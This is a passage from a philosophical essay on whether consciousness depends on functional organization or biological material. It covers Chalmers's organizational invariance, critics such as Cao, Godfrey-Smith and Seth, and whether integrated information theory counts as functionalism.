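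Whether the chemistry matters depends partly on behaviour, because Chalmers requires only a grain fine enough to determine how a system would behave. If a chip brain without adenosine signals had all of Dave's behavioural dispositions, it could still be his isomorph at a grain that leaves adenosine out, but not if it startled too late or never grew tired. The fruit-fly result suggests the chemistry affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that only this chemistry could have that effect.

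Chalmers allows a causal link to work by any means, so chips could replace nitric oxide with a radio signal that reached the same cells after the same delay. It would be harder to do all the necessary processing in the time and space available. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, and argues that such a large gap between a process and the computing needed to simulate it can make some simulations physically impossible. This is a good argument against a chip that follows every molecule, but a weaker one against a chip that tracks only the quantities that determine the cell's response, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

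### Nearly the same function

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), who credits Cao's influence, doubts in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in other hardware makes sense. He thinks two systems can only be functionally similar to some degree. If a replacement part takes a millisecond longer, or two parallel processes fall slightly out of step, the system does something slightly different. As chips replace neurons, the differences accumulate, so he sees no reason to believe that experience stays the same.

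Chalmers answers that a duplicate only has to be as reliable as the brain, which is noisy. Suppose that each time a neuron receives a certain input, it fires 9.5 to 10.5 milliseconds later. A chip that fires after 10.2 milliseconds does something the neuron could have done. Godfrey-Smith replies that this noise is part of how living systems function, and that neurons keep changing through normal use, so the effects of small differences compound.

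However, two exact copies of the same brain would also drift apart because of noise, so the fair comparison is between the range of things the brain might do and the range the chip version might do. A chip that always fired after exactly 10.2 milliseconds would be too regular, but one with its own source of random variation might not be. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that a computer model of a chaotic system like the weather soon departs from the actual weather, but can still capture how hurricanes form and how large they grow. They argue that small divergences don't show that a model brain would miss what matters for consciousness, but they don't claim that it would capture it.

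Godfrey-Smith is right that different materials probably never match exactly, so a useful principle must also cover systems that are nearly alike. But this weakens the fading argument less than he suggests. If Joe's replies came a few milliseconds late and his experience was faint, he would still be wrong about almost everything he felt. His error would be less puzzling only if his functioning had also changed so much that he no longer behaved like Dave. Godfrey-Smith claims only that we are free to ask whether biological details matter, and he defends his answer separately.

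### What the biological views require

Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two kinds of biological view. Some hold that consciousness depends on what living tissue is made of. An AND gate built as an electrical circuit and one built from water pipes process information identically, but a view of this kind could hold that only one is made of the right material for consciousness. Others hold that consciousness depends on what the tissue does, and that biology matters because it makes possible some kind of processing that other materials cannot support.

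**Godfrey-Smith** thinks consciousness requires a pattern of activity. He thinks nervous systems combine two features, point-to-point signalling through synapses and slower electrical rhythms spread over large regions. The rhythms come largely from ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire. In people, they play a role in attention, sleep and anaesthesia. He also cites fruit fly experiments from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory. In one, flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object. When the researchers linked the smaller one with reward, by using light to activate a reward circuit, the flies became more likely to attend to it, and a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronised with its flicker.

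This result connects the rhythms with attention, which differs from experience, and some other mechanism might coordinate attention equally well. Godfrey-Smith offers his view as a conjecture, which he finds attractive because a brain-wide rhythm influenced by many senses would help explain why sights, sounds, mood and bodily feelings come together in one experience. He says an artificial system might not need to be alive or contain the same materials as a fly, but it would need different hardware from present-day computers. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) summarizes this as the view that material matters "in practice, if not in principle". Godfrey-Smith's earlier *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* puts more weight on metabolism, and *Minds, machines, and molecules* describes his account as depending on the scale, context and randomness of living activity.

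**Anil Seth** thinks consciousness requires an activity that involves a material property. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be carbon-based. His definition of functional organization includes a system's internal causal structure, so he can agree with functionalists that organization matters and still deny that it is all computation. He lists precise timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and freely diffusing neurotransmitters as functions that may not be computations. He also lists functions that need a particular material property, such as digestion, circulation and metabolism.

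Seth's suggestion that consciousness depends on metabolism conflicts more sharply with Chalmers's view than Cao's argument does. A computer could have a part for every substance in a cell and follow all the right rules, but it would not break down any sugar. Chalmers already accepts that digestion is not an organizational invariant. If Seth is right, organizational invariance is false, even though metabolism is a process rather than a substance.

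**Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru's** biological computationalism may require both a pattern and a material for consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes the two features they look for. The first is hybrid computation, in which continuous processes and discrete events influence each other, as when a changing voltage triggers a spike and the spike changes the voltage. The second is that processes at different scales, from molecules to the whole brain, are so closely connected that no scale works independently, and the brain's limited energy supply shapes them all. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* describes the physical properties of living tissue as "constitutive" of the computations that can support consciousness. This could mean that the tissue is part of the computation, or that any material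 with the same relevant properties would do.

Milinkovic and Aru point out that experience is unified and sensitive to context, which their two features might help explain. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* objects that they have not shown why these features should make up consciousness rather than just being how evolution happened to build it.

### Descriptions that fit only one material

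One objection to views like these is that a fine enough description can turn any physical property into a functional one. Suppose you describe a wire by its electrical resistivity, a measure of how strongly a material opposes current. If the description requires a value below 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> ohm-metres at room temperature, silver, copper, gold and aluminium all qualify. If it requires a value between 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and 1.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, copper is the only pure metal that qualifies, even though the word "copper" doesn't appear in the description. In the same way, someone who thinks that only carbon-based brains are conscious could list everything carbon does and call the result a functional role.

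Cao quotes the philosopher William Lycan's remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain", and accepts that very fine-grained functionalism leads towards a theory that favours biological minds. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a point in 1999 that further supports the charge. The claim that humans and octopuses both feel pain despite having different brains usually relies on describing pain coarsely and brains much more finely. At the same coarse grain, the brains would have as much in common as the pains, and at a grain fine enough for the brains to differ, the pains would probably differ too. If mental and physical descriptions always match in this way, specifying a functional role at any grain just specifies a kind of brain.

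Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro use related points to defend an updated identity theory, on which kinds of mental state are kinds of physical state, and they think the burden of proof falls on those who believe in multiple realizability. Their challenge is fair, because we must compare two systems at a consistent grain before we can count them as different realizations of one function. But this doesn't show that function and material always coincide. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, compares early vision in different species and argues that different physical mechanisms produce the same functional properties at several levels. He denies that this depends on choosing coarse descriptions just to make the cases match. Cao quotes a similar point from Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares living tissue to a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it changes.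 Living cells may be crucial to what a brain does even if they can do it in many different ways.

### A test for functional roles

The charge of triviality therefore applies to some descriptions but not others. A reasonable test is that a role counts as functional only if it can be specified without naming the material and more than one kind of thing could fill it. The copper example shows why the first condition isn't enough. The alternatives must also differ in the respect under dispute, so copper's two stable isotopes don't give the narrow description two realizers in any useful sense. The alternatives don't have to exist already, as long as the laws of nature allow them.

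The view that carbon matters in itself fails the test. Campero and colleagues suggest that biologically minded people are more likely to argue that carbon is a better building material than silicon, because it forms stronger bonds and oxidizes to gases, whereas silicon oxidizes to sand. Someone who argues this values carbon for what it makes possible, and would have to accept any other material that made the same things possible.

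Godfrey-Smith's view passes, because you can describe large-scale rhythms that several senses influence without mentioning ions or proteins, and he expects that other materials could produce them. It is less clear whether his view fits organizational invariance. If you divide a brain into many small regions, each with a voltage, a rhythm is a pattern in the states of those regions. A computer with a register for each region would go through the same pattern, but Godfrey-Smith would probably say that it only calculates the rhythm. He also cares about how long processes take, while the rules in Chalmers' definition specify only the order of states.

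Seth's view passes if the role is to take in matter and energy and use them to keep rebuilding the system that does this. This role can be defined without specifying any element, but it is not an organization in Chalmers' sense, because its definition refers to matter and energy. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible non-biological example. Charged dust grains in an ionized gas can form helical strings. The strings channel the flow of gas, and the flow holds together grains that would otherwise repel one another. If the flow stops, the strings fall apart.

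Hinrichs and colleagues do not claim that these dust strings are alive. In the laboratory the strings depend on an external voltage and gas supply, so they only partly maintain themselves. Hinrichs and colleagues contrast them with a program, which someone can pause indefinitely. The contrast is less clear for the machine running the program, because the charge in ordinary computer memory leaks away within seconds unless a circuit refreshes it. A computer differs more clearly from living cells in that it doesn't find its own energy or rebuild its own parts, but the dust strings also fall short of that standard.

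Hybrid computation passes the test, perhaps too easily, since even a house with a thermostat has it. The temperature varies continuously, the heater switches on and off, and each affects the other. Milinkovic and Aru's requirement about scales is more demanding, and nobody has shown whether a non-biological system could meet it. If they mean that only the fluid interior of living cells will do, their view requires a particular material and fails the test.

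Cao's view is the hardest case. You can describe a neuron's sensitivities and the ways it modifies itself without mentioning proteins, but if she is right, perhaps nothing except a neuron could have them all. Cao replies that functionalism does not require multiple realizability. A functionalist and an identity theorist could agree about which actual systems have minds but disagree about why, and only the functionalist would change her mind about a new material that turned out to do what neurons do. But if the laws of nature allow no such material, the two views agree about every system anyone could build. Functionalism would then still explain why neurons matter, but it would lose the claim that attracted many people to it, that very different things could have minds like ours.

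Whether other materials can do the job is a question for experiments. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) recommends judging neuromorphic and analogue devices on their own terms, not by their association with ordinary digital chips. USC engineers have built one candidate, an artificial neuron based on a "diffusive memristor", in which chemicals set off the computation. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* calls it a physical replica of the biological process, unlike earlier artificial neurons that were only equations. That description comes from the engineers' own university, and setting off a signal is only a small part of the job Cao describes.

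A role can also pass the test without having anything to do with consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig ask supporters of biological views to show both that a feature is unique to living tissue and that experience depends on it. They think existing proposals usually address only one. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't combine signals in the same way.

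## Whether integrated information theory counts as functionalism

A Φ-structure passes the earlier test for functional roles because you can specify it without naming a material. Tononi and his colleagues accept that silicon units could have the same Φ-structure as neurons, but they present integrated information theory as an alternative to functionalism, as do many of its critics. Some philosophers and scientists instead classify it as an unusual kind of functionalism.

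### Structure without a required material

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Shamil Chandaria and colleagues call integrated information theory "intrinsic causal-structure functionalism" because, under the theory, two systems with exactly the same cause–effect structure have the same experience, whatever they are made of. They contrast this with computational functionalism.

They list five levels at which a theory could locate the organization that matters for consciousness: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the self-maintaining organism, and the organism together with its environment. They call all five functional, so most rival theories also count as functionalist in this sense.

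Integrated information theory excludes Ned Block's "meat hypothesis". Block distinguishes a role, which is a network of causal relations among inputs, outputs and internal states, from the mechanism that fills it. He suggests that consciousness may depend on the mechanism as well as the role, and his example of such a mechanism is the release of chemical transmitters between neurons. Comb jellies have an almost entirely electrical nervous system during at least one stage of their lives, and Block does not consider them strong candidates for consciousness. Integrated information theory implies that an all-electrical machine with a human brain's Φ-structure would be conscious, which Block could deny.

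### Whether a role can cause anything

Sánchez-Cañizares (2023), in *Integrated Information is not Causation*, lists interpretations of integrated information theory that range from panpsychism to functionalism, and cites Ignacio Cea for the functionalist one. Cea (2020) argues that the theory is a "functionalist emergentism". On his reading, an experience is a role that the whole system plays. The experience depends on the system's parts but also has causal powers beyond theirs.

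Cea thinks this combination threatens the theory's coherence. A pill is a sedative if it has some property that makes people sleepy. In any particular pill, that property is its chemistry. The chemistry puts you to sleep, and being a sedative adds no further effect. Likewise, if an experience is a role that neurons fill, the neurons seem to cause everything and the experience nothing. This is especially awkward for Tononi because his theory equates existing with having cause–effect power, so an experience with no power of its own would not exist.

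Cea's remedy is to treat experience as what fills the role instead of as the role itself. But neurons fill the role in a brain and chips would fill it in a silicon copy, so on this view it is no longer obvious that the two feel alike. The theory might then lose the feature that made it look functionalist.

Matteo Grasso and other defenders of the theory have argued that wholes do cause things, and Sánchez-Cañizares examines their example of imaginary frogs. One frog has two neurons, one that fires when a bug appears on the left and one that fires when a bug appears on the right. A large predator sets off both, and the frog jumps over it. Grasso and colleagues say that the two neurons together are a cause in their own right, which detects the predator and produces the escape. They compare this frog with two simpler frogs side by side, one that detects only left bugs and one that detects only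 right bugs. When the predator appears, both jump and happen to escape. Grasso and colleagues argue that someone who recognizes only single neurons as causes cannot distinguish this lucky pair from the frog that detects predators.

Sánchez-Cañizares replies that a reductionist, who thinks the parts explain everything the whole does, can consider how the neurons are actually connected as well as each neuron in isolation, and the connections differ in the two cases. This seems right. The theory calculates every Φ-structure from the probabilities with which units change state, so a Φ-structure cannot add anything to what those units will do next. Grasso and colleagues accept that the parts may be enough for prediction but deny that predicting an event is the same as identifying its cause. Both sides can agree that the arrangement of the parts matters, and that is enough to classify the theory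 as functionalist.

Negro (2022), in *Emergentist Integrated Information Theory*, offers Tononi another way to keep the whole's causal power. He suggests that the components' powers fuse into a new one, through which the whole system constrains its own parts. An experience would then be a power of the whole, not just a role that the parts fill. But this new power still comes from the same transition probabilities, so it is hard to see what it would add to what the connected parts already do.

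Ellia (2021), in a doctoral thesis that Tononi co-supervised, denies that the theory involves any emergence. On his account, only conscious entities exist in their own right, and the complex of units is how such an entity appears to an observer. So there is no more basic level that could do the causing in the entity's place. This answers Cea's objection only for someone who already accepts the theory's account of existence. Others will notice that the theory's method starts by manipulating the units and recording what they do.

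### Being and doing

Larissa Albantakis and Tononi give the main argument against the functionalist label in *What we are is more than what we do*, where they conclude that consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. They compare a person looking at a single dot on a blank screen with a machine that points its camera at the dot. Both locate the dot, but the person also experiences an extended space, full of places that contain, touch or overlap one another. Finding the dot requires neither this experience nor a matching structure in the machine.

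"Doing" here means performing a task. The example counts against the view, which Chalmers also rejects, that performing the right task is enough for consciousness. A functionalist who cares about internal organization can say that the person and the machine are organized differently.

Tononi and Boly add that an experience is a structure that exists here and now, not a process or a computation. This is less of a disagreement with functionalism than it sounds, because many functionalists also attribute mental states to a system at a particular time. On their view, you are in pain now because you are in a state with certain typical causes and effects. A Φ-structure is also a fact about a present state, namely how that state constrains the past and the future.

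Ellia's criticism of the unfolding argument has a similarly narrow target. He says the argument presupposes input–output functionalism, a label he takes from Negro. He imagines two patients who have lain in hospital for 20 years without responding to anyone. One recovers and reports that he was conscious all along. Ellia thinks an input–output functionalist has to give both patients the same diagnosis for those 20 years, because neither performed any function.

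An input–output functionalist can reply that a system's function includes how it would respond to later inputs, such as the treatment or change that led to the recovery. If only one patient would go on to describe 20 years of memories, the two never had the same function. The example works better against doctors who rely on present behaviour. Ellia describes a patient who seemed unresponsive but answered questions in a brain scanner by imagining tennis for "yes" and moving around her house for "no". A functionalist who counts internal states can easily say that such a patient is conscious, because her thoughts still affect one another even though they don't move her muscles.

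In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Murray Shanahan discusses Tononi and Koch's claim, which more functionalists would reject, that a computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a brain neuron by neuron. Shanahan imagines that Tononi's neurons are gradually replaced without his knowledge. Tiny robots send each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which calculates the neuron's response, and the connections between simulated neurons gradually move into the computer too. In the end, a simulation produces all the behaviour of "Twin Tononi", who still defends integrated information theory and insists that he is conscious.

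Then someone shows the twin a scan of his head. He can doubt the scan, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection, because Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he is certain of, and his twin reasons as he does. Tononi could point out that what the twin would say does not prove that the twin is conscious. But, as with the unfolded brain, it is hard to say what makes Tononi's certainty better founded than his twin's.

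In a harsher version, someone tortures the twin, erases the memory and then restores Tononi's biological neurons. Shanahan asks whether Tononi would agree to this for $10,000, since on Tononi's theory nobody would suffer. Shanahan is confident that no one would agree. A refusal would not prove much, though, because someone who was 99 per cent sure that the simulation felt nothing might still think $10,000 too little for a 1 per cent chance of being tortured.

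Shanahan ends by suggesting that the organization functionalists look for may go together with the capacity to integrate information. A modified version of Φ could then help describe that organization. The change would have to be substantial, because under the present version the simulated brain loses nearly all its Φ but keeps what Chalmers counts as the brain's functional organization.

### Neurons that could have fired

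Functionalists define mental states partly by dispositions, meaning what a system would do in various circumstances. Negro, drawing on Grasso, describes integrated information theory as going further and holding that all properties are dispositions, so that a thing's nature consists entirely in how it tends to affect other things and be affected by them. Many panpsychists say almost the opposite, that consciousness belongs to the inner nature of matter. Tononi and Koch have placed their theory close to panpsychism, but on this point it is closer to functionalism.

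Suppose you look at a blue wall, and a neuron that responds to red stays silent. If a drug had disabled that neuron, so that it could not have fired whatever colour the wall was, every neuron in your brain would still have fired or stayed silent exactly as it did. But if the neuron belongs to the complex, integrated information theory implies that your experience would have been different, because a silent neuron helps to constrain the complex's past and future only if it could have fired. The theory even implies that a cortex could support an experience while all its neurons were silent, as long as they were able to fire.

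The same thing happens with the two switches. If A and B are both down, each constrains the other's next position, so φ<sub>s</sub> is above zero. If you jam B in the down position, both switches are still down, but A can no longer affect B, so φ<sub>s</sub> is zero.

The philosopher Gary Bartlett has doubted that anyone could test the prediction about neurons. One difficulty is that a test needs some kind of report. A neuron that would have stayed silent anyway sends no spikes to the neurons that produce the report, whether or not it is disabled. So the person should say the same thing either way, even if her experience has changed. If her report does change, either the neuron would have fired before she spoke, or the drug affected other cells. Supporters of a rival theory can then explain the new report by the change in activity. The prediction is therefore harder to test than it seems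 from Albantakis's list of predictions that could fail.

Organizational invariance does not imply that disabling a silent neuron changes experience. Disabling it does change the brain's functional organization, but the principle allows systems with different organizations to have the same experience, so Chalmers can say that the loss makes no difference to experience. Tononi cannot say this if the loss changes the Φ-structure, because he identifies the experience with that structure.

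### The grain at which invariance holds

Integrated information theory conflicts with invariance at the grain of neurons, as the case of the nation showed, but its method implies an invariance principle at a finer grain. Its calculation depends only on the present states of a system's smallest physical units and the probabilities with which those states change, not on what the units are made of.

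Suppose two systems match unit for unit at the finest grain, are in the same state, and interact with surroundings that also match. Every step of the calculation then gives the same result for both, so they have the same Φ-structures and, if the theory is true, the same experiences. The surroundings have to match because a larger system that overlaps one of the two might otherwise have a higher φ<sub>s</sub>, and the theory would then not count the smaller system as conscious.

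This is Chalmers' principle with "fine enough" changed to "finest". By itself, it implies little about machines. If the smallest units are particles, a silicon chip can't match a neuron, if only because a silicon atom has 14 protons and a carbon atom has six. The theory has more implications for silicon because it also allows some differences below the grain of the complex. Ellia notes that a change in the smaller parts of a unit affects experience only if it changes the unit's state.

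Two complexes could therefore have the same experience even if their units were built differently inside. The units would have to follow the same rules, each would have to be irreducible enough to count as a unit, and no overlapping system could have a higher φ<sub>s</sub>. A unit's internal structure helps determine whether it counts as a unit, but doesn't otherwise affect how the experience feels.

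A ring of four relays, A1, A2, B1 and B2, shows what this condition excludes. At every tick, A1 takes B2's previous position, A2 takes A1's, B1 takes the opposite of A2's, and B2 takes B1's. If you look only at A2 and B2, and only at every second tick, A2 is always where B2 was when you last looked, and B2 is in the opposite position from where A2 was. These are exactly the rules for the original switches, A and B.

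If A1 and A2 together count as one part, and B1 and B2 as another, the ring has the same functional organization as the two switches. But in integrated information theory, neither pair can be a unit, because the second relay in each pair affects the first only through the other pair. The complex is the whole ring, which specifies four distinctions, one for each relay, whereas the switches specify only two. The theory implies that the ring and the switches have different experiences, though both would be extremely simple. If you replaced the electrical relays with optical ones that followed the same rules and were equally irreducible, neither Chalmers nor Tononi would expect the experience to change.

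Chalmers and Tononi also have different reasons for thinking that what a system is made of doesn't itself matter to consciousness. Chalmers argues that if it mattered, a rational person could be badly wrong about her own experience. Albantakis and Tononi argue that if a silicon brain's causal structure accounted for every feature of an experience, requiring the brain to be biological would explain nothing more. Block could answer that biology might explain why there is any experience at all, even if it doesn't explain what the experience is like.

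### Roles that end at the edge of the complex

On many functionalist accounts, pain is a state that injury typically causes and that makes you wince and avoid whatever hurt you. Schwitzgebel's definition of bare functionalism, for example, mentions stimuli and behaviour as well as other mental states. A Φ-structure includes neither stimuli nor behaviour, because it concerns only what happens within the complex. So Tononi and Boly think an experience means the same thing whether a stimulus triggered it or the person imagined or dreamt it.

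Integrated information theory and functionalism can therefore differ about whether someone is in pain. Suppose two people have complexes with the same Φ-structure, but their nerves connect those complexes to their muscles differently. When one touches a hot stove, she pulls her hand away. When the same Φ-structure occurs in the other, his arm reaches towards the stove. Integrated information theory implies that both feel the same pain. A functionalist who defines pain partly by its tendency to cause avoidance can deny that the second person is in pain. Chalmers' principle implies nothing about this case, because his definition of functional organization includes rules for outputs, and those rules differ between the two people.

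Whether integrated information theory counts as functionalism therefore depends on the definition. Chandaria and colleagues use the word to mean that organization determines experience, and that material matters only because it makes the organization possible. The theory is functionalist in that sense. Albantakis and Tononi have in mind something closer to the view that mental states are partly defined by their connections to the senses and behaviour, and the theory is not functionalist in that sense, so the two groups' claims are compatible. Under either definition, Tononi and Chalmers still disagree about simulated brains, because they disagree about which organization matters.

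### Whether systems with the same causal structure run the same computation

Chandaria and colleagues also claim that the levels of description have a fixed order. Two systems with the same intrinsic causal structure must be running the same computation, but systems running the same computation need not have the same causal structure. They model this claim on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between a task, the method for doing it, and the physical thing that carries out the method. The complete physical details determine the method, which in turn determines the result.

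They are less clear about when two different causal structures run the same computation. In a footnote, they deny that the network PQRS and the computer that simulates it share an algorithm, but they treat a deep feedforward network as algorithmically equivalent to the recurrent one it mimics. If mimicry were enough, the computer would also share PQRS's algorithm, as it does on Chalmers' definition, and the pair would give them a good example of what they need, two different causal structures running the same computation.

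The other direction, from causal structure to computation, has a counterexample if "causal structure" means a Φ-structure. In the tollbooth that runs on the network called Rich, you could rewire the gate to open whenever the first unit is on, which happens in four of the network's eight states. The gate doesn't affect the units, and they affect one another as before, so the Φ-structure stays the same. The original tollbooth computes whether eight coins have arrived, but the rewired one doesn't.

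The same could happen in a brain. Tononi and his colleagues leave the cerebellum out of the main complex, so two people's brains could have the same Φ-structure at some moment while running different computations, for example if only one person had a cerebellum that enabled her to ride a bicycle.

Chandaria and colleagues could reply that they mean the causal structure of the whole physical system, including the gate and the cerebellum, since they introduce the level as a description of the actual physical implementation. On this reading, their ordering is right, provided that an algorithm is only a pattern of operations and doesn't include what the symbols stand for. But integrated information theory makes experience depend only on the Φ-structure of one complex within the system, and that can stay the same while the computation changes.

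Still, two complexes with the same units and the same transition probabilities run the same computation among those units, though the rest of the system may use the results differently.

Chandaria and colleagues build the ordering into the statistical model they use to assess machines, which links evidence at one level to the others. Even where the ordering holds, a system can have a rich causal structure without performing a sophisticated computation. For example, one lattice of six on–off units has a Φ of 11,452 ibits, about 29 times that of PQRS. Six such units have only 64 possible states, so they could hardly contain a useful model of the world or monitor their own reasoning, two of the features that Chandaria and colleagues look for at the computational level.
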